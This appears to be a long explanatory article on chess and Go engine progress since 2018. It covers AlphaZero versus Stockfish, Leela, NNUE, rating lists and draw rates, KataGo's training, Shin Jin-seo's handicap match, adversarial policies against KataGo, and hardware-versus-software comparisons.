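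Under the Elo formula, a score of 57.45% corresponds to a lead of 52 points. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* gives the lead as 104 points and describes the result as roughly the same as before. If the games were independent, the 95% range for the 52-point lead is about 44 to 60 points, compared with 68 to 134 for the first match. The critics therefore seem to have been partly right, because fairer conditions may have roughly halved AlphaZero's lead. Longer games may also have produced more draws, and AlphaZero's network came from a new training run, so the fairer conditions may not explain the whole change.

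DeepMind also answered the other objections with separate matches:

- **A newer opponent.** AlphaZero did about as well against the development version of Stockfish from 13 January 2018, which was close to Stockfish 9.
- **An opening book.** Stockfish won a substantial number of games with a strong book, mostly with White, but still lost the match. AlphaZero had to vary its own openings at random to avoid repeating games, which cost it some losses.
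- **Set openings.** AlphaZero won from each of the most popular human openings, with 400 games per opening. It also won a match from 50 positions used in the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, a leading tournament for engines.
- **Less thinking time.** AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long.

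Together these matches make it very likely that AlphaZero was the stronger player on the machines that DeepMind chose. But the two programs ran on different hardware. AlphaZero used four TPUs, each about as fast as a high-end graphics card of the time, and Stockfish could not use such chips. The time-odds games show that AlphaZero could have been several times slower and still won. But DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so its rivals' programmers could not test it on hardware they chose. Volunteers had to rebuild it from the published descriptions, as Leela Chess Zero.

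## Chess engines since 2018: neural evaluation, more draws and Stockfish 19

### Leela Chess Zero

In early 2018 Gary Linscott, the creator of Fishtest, started Leela Chess Zero as an open project to reproduce AlphaZero and its training method. Volunteers ran the training games on their graphics cards, and a central server used those games to train the network and sent out each new version. The project took months to do the training that DeepMind had done in hours with 5,000 TPUs.

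Leela was soon about as strong as Stockfish. In the 100-game final of the Top Chess Engine Championship's 14th season, Stockfish won by a single point, 50½–49½. Leela won the next final 53½–46½ in 2019 and another 52½–47½ in 2020, but Stockfish has won every season since. These margins are small for 100 games. When Stockfish won the 19th season's final 54½–45½, with 18 wins, 9 losses and 73 draws, the 95% range for its score ran from 49.5% to 59.5%, which just includes an even score. The two engines' ratings on the Swedish list were also too close to show which was stronger. *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2021-07-28* (Sandin, 2021) put Leela first at 3581 and Stockfish 13 second at 3573, with error margins of about 40 points each.

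Leela's first networks, like AlphaZero's, were convolutional. In each layer, a square receives information only from the squares next to it, so the effect of a bishop on a1 needs seven layers to reach h8. In the early 2020s Leela's developers switched to transformers, which are also used in language models. A transformer compares every square with every other square in each layer, so it can connect a1 and h8 in a single layer. It learns in training which pairs of squares matter.

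These networks play well even without search. A contributor to the Lichess forum discussion *ELO rating* describes a bot that plays the move to which Leela's network assigns the highest probability, and puts its blitz rating on that site at 2600. With search, Leela is close to the top. In September 2026 Banks listed a version with a transformer network at 4080 for Fischer random chess, against 4093 for Stockfish 18 and 4101 for Reckless, the leading engine. Leela's margin of error was 21 points, so the order of the three is uncertain. Leela's rating depends heavily on the graphics card. On CCRL's blitz list in May 2026, an older version on an older card was 89 points behind Stockfish.

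### NNUE: a network for ordinary processors

A network like Leela's would have been far too slow for Stockfish's alpha-beta search on an ordinary processor. In 2018, the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu designed a network for shogi that was fast enough for this kind of search. It is called NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network". Stockfish's developers added it to their engine on 6 August 2020 and released it in Stockfish 12 that September.

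NNUE saves work because two neighbouring positions in a search differ by only one move. Its inputs are yes-or-no facts about a king and one other piece, for example "White's king is on g1 and a white knight is on f3". There are 64 squares for the king, ten kinds of other piece (five for each colour) and 64 squares for that piece, which makes 40,960 inputs. Another 64 left over from shogi make 41,024. Each input has 256 weights, so there are about 10.5 million weights in all, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

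Although the list of inputs is long, at most 30 of them are true for either king at one time, because a chess position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings. The first layer adds up the weights of the true inputs, which gives 256 sums for White's king and another 256 for Black's. Suppose White now moves the knight from f3 to e5:

1. "King on g1, knight on f3" stops being true, so the engine subtracts its 256 weights from the sums for White's king.
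2. "King on g1, knight on e5" becomes true, so the engine adds its 256 weights.
3. The engine makes the same two changes to the sums for Black's king.

That takes 1,024 additions and subtractions. Calculating the sums from scratch would take up to 15,360, or 15 times as many. A capture takes slightly more than an ordinary move, because another piece disappears. A king move takes the most, because it changes every input for that king, so the engine has to rebuild half of the sums.

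The 512 sums then pass through two layers of 32 numbers each, which produce a single evaluation. This part of the network has only about 17,000 weights, and the engine can store them as small whole numbers, which ordinary processors multiply many at a time. In Pohl's *VLTC Stockfish testing* (2026), Stockfish 19 examines about 500,000 positions a second on one processor thread. AlphaZero examined 80,000 a second with four TPUs.

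The first chess version of the network improved Stockfish, even though it kept a board rotation from shogi. To use the same weights for both players, the program rotated the board for Black. The two sides of a chessboard are mirror images, so rotation puts Black's king on d1, while White's starts on e1. The same weights therefore had to handle kingside castling to the right for White and to the left for Black.

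### The gain from NNUE

Computer Chess Index rates Stockfish at three time limits. Between version 11, from January 2020, and version 12, the first with the NNUE neural network, the rating rose by 168 points at the shortest limit, 105 at the middle one and 90 at the longest. The step from version 10 to 11 had taken almost 14 months and added only 29, 61 and 47 points respectively. Most of the later gain probably came from the network, though other changes may have contributed. The Chessprogramming wiki describes tests of 40,000 games each from August 2020, in which Stockfish's strength rose sharply as soon as the developers added NNUE.

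Stockfish may have caught up with AlphaZero even before this. Its developers estimated that version 11 was 150 points stronger than the version AlphaZero had beaten, while AlphaZero's lead had been 52 to 100 points. The estimate comes from games between versions of Stockfish, so the gain may be smaller against other engines. Still, three years of small changes to a handwritten evaluation and a conventional search had closed most or all of the gap.

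Nasu thought that three more techniques from shogi could add another 100 to 200 points: tuning all the engine's settings together, using different evaluations for different stages of the game, and generating an opening book automatically. Stockfish gained 135 to 227 points on the Computer Chess Index between versions 12 and 18, though many changes besides the ones Nasu proposed contributed to that gain.

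### One engine teaches another

Training a network like this requires a very large set of positions with a good evaluation for each. Stockfish can produce these evaluations by searching the positions, much as AlphaGo Zero used search to train its own network. But Leela's network is much larger and evaluates a single position more accurately, so Stockfish's developers began to train their small network to reproduce Leela's evaluations.

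After training on billions of positions, the small network approximates Leela's evaluations fairly well with a tiny fraction of the computation. It can't store everything the large network has learned, but searching further ahead makes up for some of what is missing.

The developers have relied on this method more and more. In 2023 they credited Leela's data with part of the improvement in Stockfish 16, and when they released Stockfish 17 in 2024, they called the data essential. The training data for Stockfish 18 included over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For Stockfish 19, the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore their whole training set, which had grown to hundreds of billions of positions.

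Leela learned from self-play, so most of Stockfish's evaluation now comes indirectly from games that no human played. In February 2024 Stockfish 16.1 removed the last of its handwritten evaluation, which version 12 had kept for some positions. Chess programs had used such evaluations since Bernstein's in the 1950s.

Programmers still choose the network's inputs. They added inputs that show which pieces are under threat in Stockfish 18, and inputs for pairs of pawns in Stockfish 19. In Deep Blue's time, programmers would also have had to decide how many points a threat was worth. Training now determines that, and the developers keep new inputs if the engine wins more games with them.

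They also continue to write the search. Version 18 uses a method called correction history to adjust the network's evaluations during a game. If the search repeatedly finds that positions of a certain kind are worse than the network estimated, the engine lowers its estimate for similar positions. This lets Stockfish correct some errors it inherited from Leela without retraining the network.

With these methods, Stockfish now does better in tournaments than the engine it learned from. On the fastest computers, it can search more than 500 million positions a second, two and a half times as many as Deep Blue could, and it evaluates each one far better.

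### Stockfish 16 to 19

Stockfish's developers announce how much each release gains against an earlier one. Pohl has tested the same releases independently, running 3,000 games between each one and Stockfish 19. The games use one processor thread and allow each side 30 minutes plus five seconds a move.

| Version | Released | Gain stated by the developers | Pohl's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | up to 50 over version 15 | 3811 |
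| Stockfish 16.1 | February 2024 | up to 27 over version 16 | 3830 |
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | up to 46 over version 16 | 3846 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | March 2025 | up to 20 over version 17 | 3857 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | up to 46 over version 17 | 3875 |
| Stockfish 19 | September 2026 | up to 44 over version 18 | 3905 |

The announced gains from version 16 to version 19 add up to as much as 136 points, but Pohl measured 94. The margin of error on each older version's rating is about nine points, too small to explain the difference. The "up to" in the announcements presumably refers to the best of several tests, and the announcements don't give the time limits or the openings. In 2020, the developers' standard long tests gave each side only 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move on a single core, far less time than Pohl allows. With more time, the older and newer versions both play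 better and the gap between them tends to shrink, as the gain from NNUE did on Computer Chess Index.

Pohl's figures still amount to about 30 points a year, and progress has continued since the release of Stockfish 19. Eleven weeks after that release, a development version from 22 November 2026 scored 52.2% against Stockfish 19, a lead of 15 points. Four earlier development versions had leads of 3 to 11 points. The margins of error overlap, but all five versions came out ahead.

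The developers also estimated that upgrading from Stockfish 14 to Stockfish 17 would let someone analyse games at least six times as fast at about the same quality. The two releases were 38 months apart, so the time needed for a given quality of analysis halved about every 15 months. This figure may be more useful to people who study chess with the engine, because it doesn't depend on how often the engine beats an opponent.

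### The flat record on CCRL

CCRL's blitz list shows hardly any of this progress. In March 2024, CCRL rated Stockfish 14.1 at 3782, version 15 at 3797, version 16 at 3804 and version 16.1 at 3794, all on eight processors. CCRL (2026) ranked Stockfish 17.1 first in May at 3792, plus or minus 10, also on eight processors. Between versions 15 and 17.1, the developers' stated gains add up to as much as 116 points, while the CCRL rating fell by five. Computer Chess Index shows gains of 22 to 63 points over the same versions, depending on the time limit.

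CCRL's blitz ratings from July 2021 and May 2026 are not directly comparable because the time limit changed. A top rating of 3745 in July 2021 would imply a gain of 47 points by May 2026. Banks (2021), *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (17th July 2021)*, gave the blitz limit as 40 moves in two minutes. According to a comment on Banks (2023), *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (26th February 2023)*, the testers later switched to two minutes for the whole game plus one second a move. CCRL now keeps the older list in a separate archive. Comparing Stockfish 14.1 with 17.1 avoids this problem and shows a gain of only 10 points.

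The May 2026 list is also out of date at the top. It shows only the best version of each engine, and it omits Stockfish 18, released that January. CCRL was just beginning to test Stockfish 19 on the slower list in September. The newest releases might add some points, but they don't explain why versions 15 to 17.1 made no visible progress.

The main reason is that Stockfish hardly ever loses on this list, and most of its games are draws. Version 17.1 scored 62.2% over 3,086 games and drew 74.8% of them, so it must have won about 24.8% and lost about 0.4%, or roughly a dozen games. If it had drawn those dozen games, its score would have been 62.4% and its rating only about 1.5 points higher. To rise much further, Stockfish would have to win games it now draws, and CCRL's ordinary openings give it few chances to do so against strong opponents.

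Other engines have the same difficulty, and the top ten on the list are now within 40 points of one another. Reckless running on one processor has the same rating as the fifth-placed engine running on eight. Reckless drew 89.9% of its 1,590 single-processor games and lost about four.

An engine's rating also depends on how it plays against weaker opponents, so a new version can beat its predecessor without doing better against the other engines on a rating list. Some engines have a setting called contempt, which makes them avoid draws by accepting slightly worse positions if the game stays complicated. Stockfish 14 did not use it. After about 370 games on CCRL's slower list, it was rated below Stockfish 13, and a commenter on Banks's 2021 post blamed the missing contempt. That explanation is plausible, but 370 games are too few to prove much.

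### How draws shrink a rating gap

Suppose one engine is clearly better than another and wins nine out of every ten games that don't end in a draw. If D is the share of draws, its score is

score = D/2 + 0.9 × (1 − D)

The Elo formula then gives very different leads for the same superiority in decisive games:

| Share of draws | Score of the better engine | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 382 |
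| 50% | 70% | 147 |
| 90% | 54% | 28 |
| 98% | 50.8% | 6 |

If 90% of games were drawn, even an engine that never lost would score only 55%, a lead of 35 Elo points. Better play by both engines can therefore reduce the rating gap between them, even if the stronger one improves more.

In March 2024 the flat ratings led to an argument among CCRL's followers. "CCRL solved chess," wrote the programmer Andreas Matthies. Another contributor guessed that switching to a different set of balanced openings could move a top engine's rating by as much as 10 points, and called it pointless to keep testing these engines in the traditional way. Banks replied that changing the method would invalidate all of CCRL's testing. CCRL needs constant conditions to compare a 2026 engine with one from 2006, but those conditions no longer distinguish well between the best 2026 engines.

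### Unbalanced openings and game pairs

Draws are even more common when all the players are strong. In an event among engines with NNUE, the hobby tester SCCT found that 93% of 7,580 games were draws. According to a contributor to *ELO rating*, Stockfish's developers stopped using balanced openings in their main progress tests when they released version 16 in June 2023, because decisive games had become too rare to justify the computing time.

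Testers now start many games from positions where White already has a large advantage, close to the line between a draw and a win, so that small differences in skill decide more games. To keep the match fair, the engines play each opening twice and swap colours. If both win with White, the pair of games is tied 1–1. If one wins with White and draws with Black, it wins the pair 1½–½.

These openings strongly favour White. In Pohl's 39,000 games, White won 14,243, Black won 41, and the rest were draws. An engine can therefore lose a game without playing worse than its opponent, so a single result is little evidence of which engine is stronger until they have swapped colours.

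An engine's measured lead over another can depend heavily on whether games are counted singly or in pairs. In a match recorded by Next Chess Move, a development version of Stockfish from September 2025 played 488 games against Stockfish 15, winning 196, losing 42 and drawing 250. That is a score of 65.8%, or a lead of 114 Elo points. The same games form 244 pairs, of which the newer version won 156, tied 84 and lost four. Counting each pair as one result gives a score of 81.1%, or a lead of 254 points.

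The difference comes mainly from pairs in which the newer version won one game and drew the other. Such a pair counts as a complete victory when pairs are counted, but as a 75% score when games are counted singly. The newer version lost 42 games, but in 38 of those cases it won the other game from the same opening. Both methods score these 38 pairs at 50%.

Counting pairs is a sensible way to find out which version is better, and Stefan Pohl Computer Chess quotes a suggestion from Stockfish's maintainer to score only the pairs for this purpose. However, a lead measured in pairs is on a different scale from one measured in games, so neither 114 nor 254 is the true lead, and neither can be added to a rating from ordinary openings.

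Removing draws altogether widens the rating gaps further. In 2021, Schröder recalculated another rating list this way in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws*. Stockfish 13, which had won 1,157 of its 1,203 decisive games, was rated 4098. A development version from that May won 97% of its decisive games, a slightly higher share than Stockfish 13, but was rated 39 points lower. Its margin of error was 83 points, so the order means little. Discarding draws leaves far fewer games for measuring the gaps.

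The unbalanced openings explain much of why Stockfish's announced gains differ from its CCRL ratings. Recent versions are better than older ones at converting difficult advantages into wins and at defending difficult positions. But such positions seldom arise from ordinary openings against a strong opponent, so the improvement seldom changes the result.

### How close the engines are to perfect play

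Nearly all experts believe that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, the best an engine can do against a perfect opponent is draw every game. Three kinds of evidence bear on how far engines are from that limit.

The most exact evidence of how well Stockfish plays endings comes from endgame tables, which list the result of perfect play in every position with up to seven pieces. If Stockfish played these endings badly, access to the tables would make it much stronger. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish wiki, reports how much the tables helped in fast games from unbalanced openings.

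| Version | Rating points gained from six-piece tables |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 11 | 15.8 |
| Stockfish 12 | 7.2 |
| Stockfish 13 | 11.1 |
| Stockfish 14 | 7.3 |
| Stockfish 15 | 2.7 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | 1.3 |

The last figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the tables may no longer help at all. Stockfish can now get nearly the same results without them, even with ten seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. It may still miss the best move in some endings, because a mistake that doesn't change the result of a game doesn't affect the figure. The tables cover positions with at most seven pieces, so they can't be used to test its play with more pieces on the board, when most games are decided.

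For those positions there are large collections of engine analysis but no proofs. One collection, ChessDB, had evaluations of more than 45 billion positions by September 2024, after hundreds of processor cores had run Stockfish on it for a year and a half. Such collections can show where a quick search gives a different result from a longer one, but both results may be wrong.

Correspondence chess gives indirect evidence about full games. Its players may use engines and have about five days for each move. One contributor to *ELO rating* pointed to a world championship final in which the only wins and losses followed the death of a player. Another replied that earlier rounds still had decisive games, but the example given was played between 2017 and 2020, mostly before NNUE, so it is weak evidence about current engines.

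So many draws make it likely that careful play with a modern engine is very hard to beat, but they are weaker evidence that the play is perfect. Two players who use the same engine share its blind spots, so if one makes a mistake the engine can't detect, the other probably won't punish it. The game then ends in a draw even though a better player could have won.

Estimates of the highest possible rating are even weaker. In December 2024, Banks noted in *Progress over the last 18 years* that Stockfish 17 was 950 points above Spike 1.1, a 2006 engine, on CCRL's slower list, and wondered when the gap would reach 1,000. Graham Laight, another contributor, replied that, judging by charts of draw rates against ratings, a player seemed to become unbeatable at around 4200. Stockfish was then at about 3640, so the estimate extends the charts 560 points beyond the strongest engine on the list. It also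 applies to only one rating scale. On CCRL's list for Fischer random chess, Reckless is already at 4101.

A perfect player might not be rated much higher than Stockfish. If it won two games out of 1,000 against Stockfish and drew the rest, its rating would be less than one Elo point higher. It might even do worse than Stockfish against weaker engines, because a complete table of chess would only classify moves as winning, drawing or losing. Many moves at the start of the game probably draw, and a player that chose among them at random would never lose but would often pass up moves that a weaker opponent would find hard to answer.

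The ceiling therefore depends on the opponents and openings as well as the quality of play. From the ordinary starting position, Stockfish may already be within a few points of the ceiling against other top engines. It still has room to improve in Pohl's unbalanced openings. A version eleven weeks newer outscored Stockfish 19 there, which could not have happened if Stockfish 19 had played those positions perfectly.

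## Go engines since 2018: KataGo, continued gains and remaining weaknesses

Draws don't limit the ratings of Go engines as they do in chess. White, who moves second, usually receives 7.5 extra points as compensation, and the half point makes a tie impossible. A slightly better engine can win game after game by half a point, so its rating keeps rising. But the strongest Go engines play mostly against other versions of themselves, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain would carry over to games against other opponents.

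### Three open engines

AlphaGo Zero was not publicly available, so other programmers rebuilt it from DeepMind's description. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo for about two weeks on 2,000 GPUs, a total of 74 GPU-years. According to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), ELF OpenGo reached a superhuman level and beat professional players. Leela Zero relied on volunteers' graphics cards for several years.

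Other companies soon had engines this strong. In January 2019 HanDol, made by the Korean games publisher NHN, beat the 18-year-old Korean champion Shin Jin-seo, who was the fifth professional to lose to it. Shin told Aju News that his generation would find it difficult to win "even if they work hard".

The third open engine, KataGo, needed far less computing power. Its creator, David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, trained it for 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type that Facebook had used. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo's final network with 1.4 GPU-years of computing, about a fiftieth of ELF's total. By what Wu calls a conservative comparison, KataGo was also at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero.

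### Where the savings came from

KataGo played 4.2 million training games, close to the roughly 5 million in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Each game took much less computation, partly because Wu varied the amount of search from move to move.

An engine that trains on its own games has two things to learn, and they compete for computing time. To forecast results it needs many games, because each game has only one result. To choose better moves it needs long searches, because a short search mostly confirms what the network already suggested. KataGo made a full search on a random quarter of its turns and a quick one on the rest, and trained only on the turns with a full search. In the first two days a full search examined up to 600 positions and a quick one 100, so the average was

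0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225

With the same computing power, KataGo could therefore play 2.7 times as many games as it could have by searching 600 positions on every turn, but it got a third fewer fully searched positions. Wu later raised the search limits to 1,000 and 200 positions, for an average of 400. AlphaGo Zero had used 1,600 on every move.

KataGo also started with a small network and moved to larger ones as training went on. The first had 6 blocks and stored 96 numbers for each point on the board, and the last had 20 blocks and stored 256. The computation needed to run a network grows roughly with the number of blocks times the square of the amount stored per point, so the first network needed about 1/24 as much as the last. KataGo did not use the largest network until day seven.

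KataGo also trained more efficiently by learning more from each game. AlphaGo Zero's network learned only who had won, while KataGo's also predicts the final score and who will own each point on the board. Suppose Black loses because White captures a corner of 20 points, and the network had given Black a 90% chance of owning each of them. Comparing the ownership predictions with the final board shows which part the network got wrong, which the result alone can't show. The training penalty is −ln(0.1), or 2.30, for each point in that corner, but only 0.11 for a point where the network gave the actual owner a 90% chance. Training therefore mainly corrects the predictions for that corner. In Wu's shorter test runs, these extra predictions still sped up learning when the network was close to professional strength.

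Wu added some features that would suit other games, such as a prediction of the opponent's reply and network layers that combine information from the whole board. Others were specific to Go. KataGo started from random play without human games, but its network also received some programmer-chosen facts about the position. These inputs helped noticeably, so Wu concluded that they were still useful even though AlphaZero had succeeded without them.

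### From 2019 to the first transformers

KataGo's next long run, from December 2019 to June 2020, took 12 to 14 days to surpass the network from the 19-day run. According to KataGo's published history, the new run finished more than 700 Elo points ahead of that network, which corresponds to an expected score of at least 98%. By then KataGo was also clearly stronger than Leela Zero running Leela Zero's best networks.

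Volunteers have supplied KataGo's training games since November 2020. By KataGo's count, the total was 59.7 million games in April 2024 and 106.3 million, from 1,520 contributors, in November 2026. Volunteers supplied about 1.5 million games a month both before and after April 2024, although the networks changed.

| Date | New network | What KataGo's developers reported |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 18 blocks, with a new internal structure | About as strong as the older 60-block network, but faster |
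| May 2024 | 28 blocks | Slower, but probably stronger than the 18-block networks in equal time |
| March 2026 | 28 blocks, with a new method of adjusting the weights | Strong, though trained mostly on existing games |
| April 2026 | 40 blocks, from an outside group | "Very strong", and soon in use for new training games |
| July 2026 | First transformers | Stronger and more efficient than all earlier models |

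The March 2026 network learned mostly from games that were already public, which is evidence that KataGo had been limited partly by how much its earlier networks learned from those games. In September the developers said that training problems were probably also holding the transformers back. By November the newest transformer was the highest-rated network on the site.

KataGo has therefore kept improving. It is harder to judge whether its progress has slowed, because the newer networks differ so much in size and speed that their ratings can't be compared directly with the 700 points gained in 2019–20.

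### What KataGo's ratings measure

Volunteers' computers had played over 2.1 million rating games between KataGo networks by November 2026. Each side examines the same number of positions per move, usually several hundred, because a fixed thinking time would allow more positions on faster machines. This favours large networks, which take longer to evaluate each position.

Suppose a new network is 250 points stronger than an old one in these games but runs at half the speed. Given equal time, the old network examines twice as many positions. KataGo's developers estimate that doubling the speed is worth 150 to 250 points, so the new network's lead in practical use would be between 0 and 100 points.

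The developers also warn that the ratings may be "mildly inflated" because KataGo's networks play only each other. The networks have learned from largely the same games and probably share many habits. A network that learns to exploit one of those habits gains points against the whole group, but not against an opponent without it. The developers try to limit this inflation by including a variety of networks.

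There is a smaller problem with singling out the strongest network. Wu, writing as lightvector, in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, explained that the site subtracts twice the uncertainty from each rating and picks the highest result. That is a sensible precaution, but the site had 958 networks by November 2026. Even if all were equally strong, about 22 of them would have ratings too high by more than that margin. One user in the same discussion noticed that the top network's rating, then about 13,227, had fallen considerably after more games. (That number is on a different scale from AlphaGo Zero's 5,185.)

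### Handicap games against professionals

Engines now win practically all even games against people, so those games no longer measure an engine's progress, but handicap games still can. With a two-stone handicap, Black begins with two stones on the board and White gets only half a point of compensation. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse values this handicap at about 18 points. He says the Chinese engine FineArt, which professionals can challenge online at this handicap, wins about 90% of the games, and slightly fewer against the very best players.

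In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul. He lost the first game and won the other two, by 4½ and 11½ points. If he had the same 10% chance of winning each game that professionals have against FineArt, he would have won at least two of the three less than 3% of the time. So either Shin is far better than FineArt's usual opponents or the conditions helped him.

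Both are likely. Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds a move, while FineArt's opponents get one minute a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not search during Shin's turns, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo also has a mode for handicap games, which it learned from games in which one side could search more than the other. In this mode it plays more aggressively, on the assumption that a weaker opponent won't find the refutation. KataGo's first move of the match was so strange that Morse at first thought the mode was on, but he now believes that the organisers had switched it off.

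Shin chose his strategy to suit the handicap. In the first game he started a fight in the centre and lost it. In the second he opened with the "flying knife", a long sequence that fills a whole corner and leaves less room for complications. In the third he avoided fighting and concentrated on territory, according to *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) in the Korean newspaper 서울신문.

From a starting lead of about 18½ points, Shin gave up 14 in the second game and only seven in the third. Taken literally, the last figure would mean that he could play KataGo on nearly level terms if he had the first move and White got no compensation. Morse calls that "absurd". A player with a large lead can give away points to simplify the position and still win, and Shin did so deliberately. KataGo, without its handicap mode, did little to prevent this.

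A two-stone handicap therefore seems to be enough for the best human under favourable conditions, but too little for most professionals. In March 2016 Zen, a leading engine of the older kind, still needed a three-stone handicap against Kobayashi Koichi. The handicap has thus shifted by about five stones in ten years, from three for the engine to two for the human. Much of that shift only reflects how far Zen was behind AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol without a handicap in the same month. The two-stone results do not establish a trend since then, because the engines and time limits differed. The sponsors of Shin's match plan to repeat it every year with stronger settings, which could eventually show a trend.

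### How much room is left

Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone (about 14 points) of perfect play, and probably within seven or eight points. The main reason for this estimate is that games between top engines are extremely close, with errors that often amount to a fraction of a point.

This is weak evidence, because two copies of KataGo share the same blind spots. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites the example of awari, an African board game that computers have completely solved. The two top awari programs, which researchers had assumed were almost perfect, chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time when checked against the solution.

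KataGo's analysis of the 9 by 9 board, which has less than a quarter as many points as the full board, also contains errors. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a collection of opening analysis about 70% larger than the previous version. Most of the lines that KataGo considered drawn in 2024 stayed that way, but its evaluation of some other moves changed a great deal.

If Morse is nevertheless right, no future engine could give Shin much more than one extra stone. Elo ratings could still rise much further, because a perfect player who beat KataGo by half a point every time would score 100%. A gain of hundreds of Elo points against other engines may therefore be worth only a few points on the board and barely change the handicap a professional needs.

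### Engines that beat KataGo without playing well

Researchers found KataGo's worst mistakes by looking for them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. This opponent won more than 99% of its games when KataGo did not search, and more than 97% when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

The opponent doesn't play Go well in general. It leads KataGo into building a ring of stones around a smaller group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. The network's training data presumably included few such positions, because nothing in self-play led KataGo to create them. Deeper search helps little if the network misevaluates every position along the way.

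The same trick worked against other strong Go engines, although Wang's group had not trained its program against them. People could also learn it. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever* reports that the amateur Kellin Pelrine used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023. Those wins came three years before Shin won his match, so PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* was wrong to describe Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo.

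The Elo formula would convert Pelrine's score into a lead of 458 points over KataGo, and the trained opponent's 97% into a lead of about 600. These numbers are useless as measures of skill at Go because the formula assumes that a player who beats a stronger player will also beat a weaker one. No set of Elo ratings can fit the results here, since the trained opponent plays badly but beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and any professional would presumably beat the trained opponent.

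KataGo's high rating still correctly predicted its results in ordinary games. But the rating can't guarantee that KataGo won't fail in rare positions if nobody in the rated games tries to reach them, however many games are played.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on the positions it misjudged. Morse says that the best-known attack no longer works and that Shin did not use it in 2026. But Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to resist their attack, so the failure of one well-known attack is only limited evidence that the weakness is gone. Morse also expects that KataGo has many other weaknesses, most of them harder for people to understand, but finds them uninteresting because more training can remove each one. That may be true, but someone has to find each weakness first, and millions of games of self-play had not exposed the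 one that Wang and colleagues exploited.

### How human players improved

Human play has improved too. A 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman engine to judge professional players' moves. Scientific American reports that the quality of their decisions stayed about the same for 66 years, then began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also began introducing new moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to good play than familiar ones.

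An engine is the best available way to judge play, but players who copy its top-rated openings will score better even if they understand them no better than before. In *Unleashing human potential*, Minkyu Shin argues that engines have not only supplied moves to copy but also prompted players to break with traditional strategies. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* is less positive, and describes professionals who reproduce an engine's suggestions instead of developing a style. It reports that Shin Jin-seo's moves match the engine's choices more than 37% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret because several moves in a position are often about equally good.

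KataGo is especially useful for study because it forecasts the score. Earlier engines gave only a chance of winning, but people judge a position by counting points. With KataGo, a player can try a move and see how many points it loses. According to Morse, top professionals have learned more from engines about general principles of opening play than about exact sequences. Morse also considers Shin Jin-seo the strongest human player in history.

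The second game of the 2026 match shows one way engines help people play against them. KataGo evaluated the flying knife as a difficult fight in which a human would probably go wrong. Shin played it perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's answers.

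## How much came from hardware, search and software

The best program on the Swedish rating list in 1984 was rated 1631 and ran on a 4 MHz processor, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). Stockfish 12, which led the list in 2020, ran at 3.6 GHz. The programs and the computers improved together, so the list can't show how much either would have raised ratings alone.

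### Swapping engines and computers

In July 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate the two. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes taking a leading engine from each of two periods and playing two matches:

- **New engine on old hardware.** The old engine runs on a computer of its own time. How little of that computing power does the new engine need to beat it?
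- **Old engine on new hardware.** The new engine runs on a modern computer. How much more computing power does the old engine need to keep up?

Estimates of software progress may differ widely depending on whether they measure the computing power a new engine needs to match an old one, or the power the old engine needs to match the new one. In Christiano's example, the new engine needs only 1% of the old computer's power, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new computer's power. Programmers write for the computers they have, so a modern engine contains methods that help only in deep searches, and an old engine may handle such searches badly. If the old engine's rating levelled off at 3000 however long it searched, no computer could raise it to 3500.

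Matches on old hardware therefore measure progress at a task that programmers have stopped working on, and probably understate what they could have achieved. Matches on new hardware also include gains from adapting software to faster machines. Christiano wanted to exclude opening books and endgame tables that required more computing to produce than the old engine's owner could have afforded, because the test would otherwise count gains from hardware as gains from software.

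### A new engine on an old computer

Hippke, a contributor to the same forum, had already tried something close to the test on old hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Stockfish 8 played about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and several older engines. Hippke limited the number of nodes it could search in a game, then used old benchmarks to work out which computers could have searched that many at tournament pace.

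On a 2019 computer, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. When slowed to 68 million instructions per second, its rating fell to 2850, roughly Kasparov's level. A 100 MHz Intel 486, introduced in 1994, ran 70 million instructions per second. With better software, a home computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did so with 480 special chips. The 2019 computer was nearly 1,500 times as fast as the 486, or about ten and a half doublings in speed, so the 550-point difference in rating works out to about 52 points per doubling.

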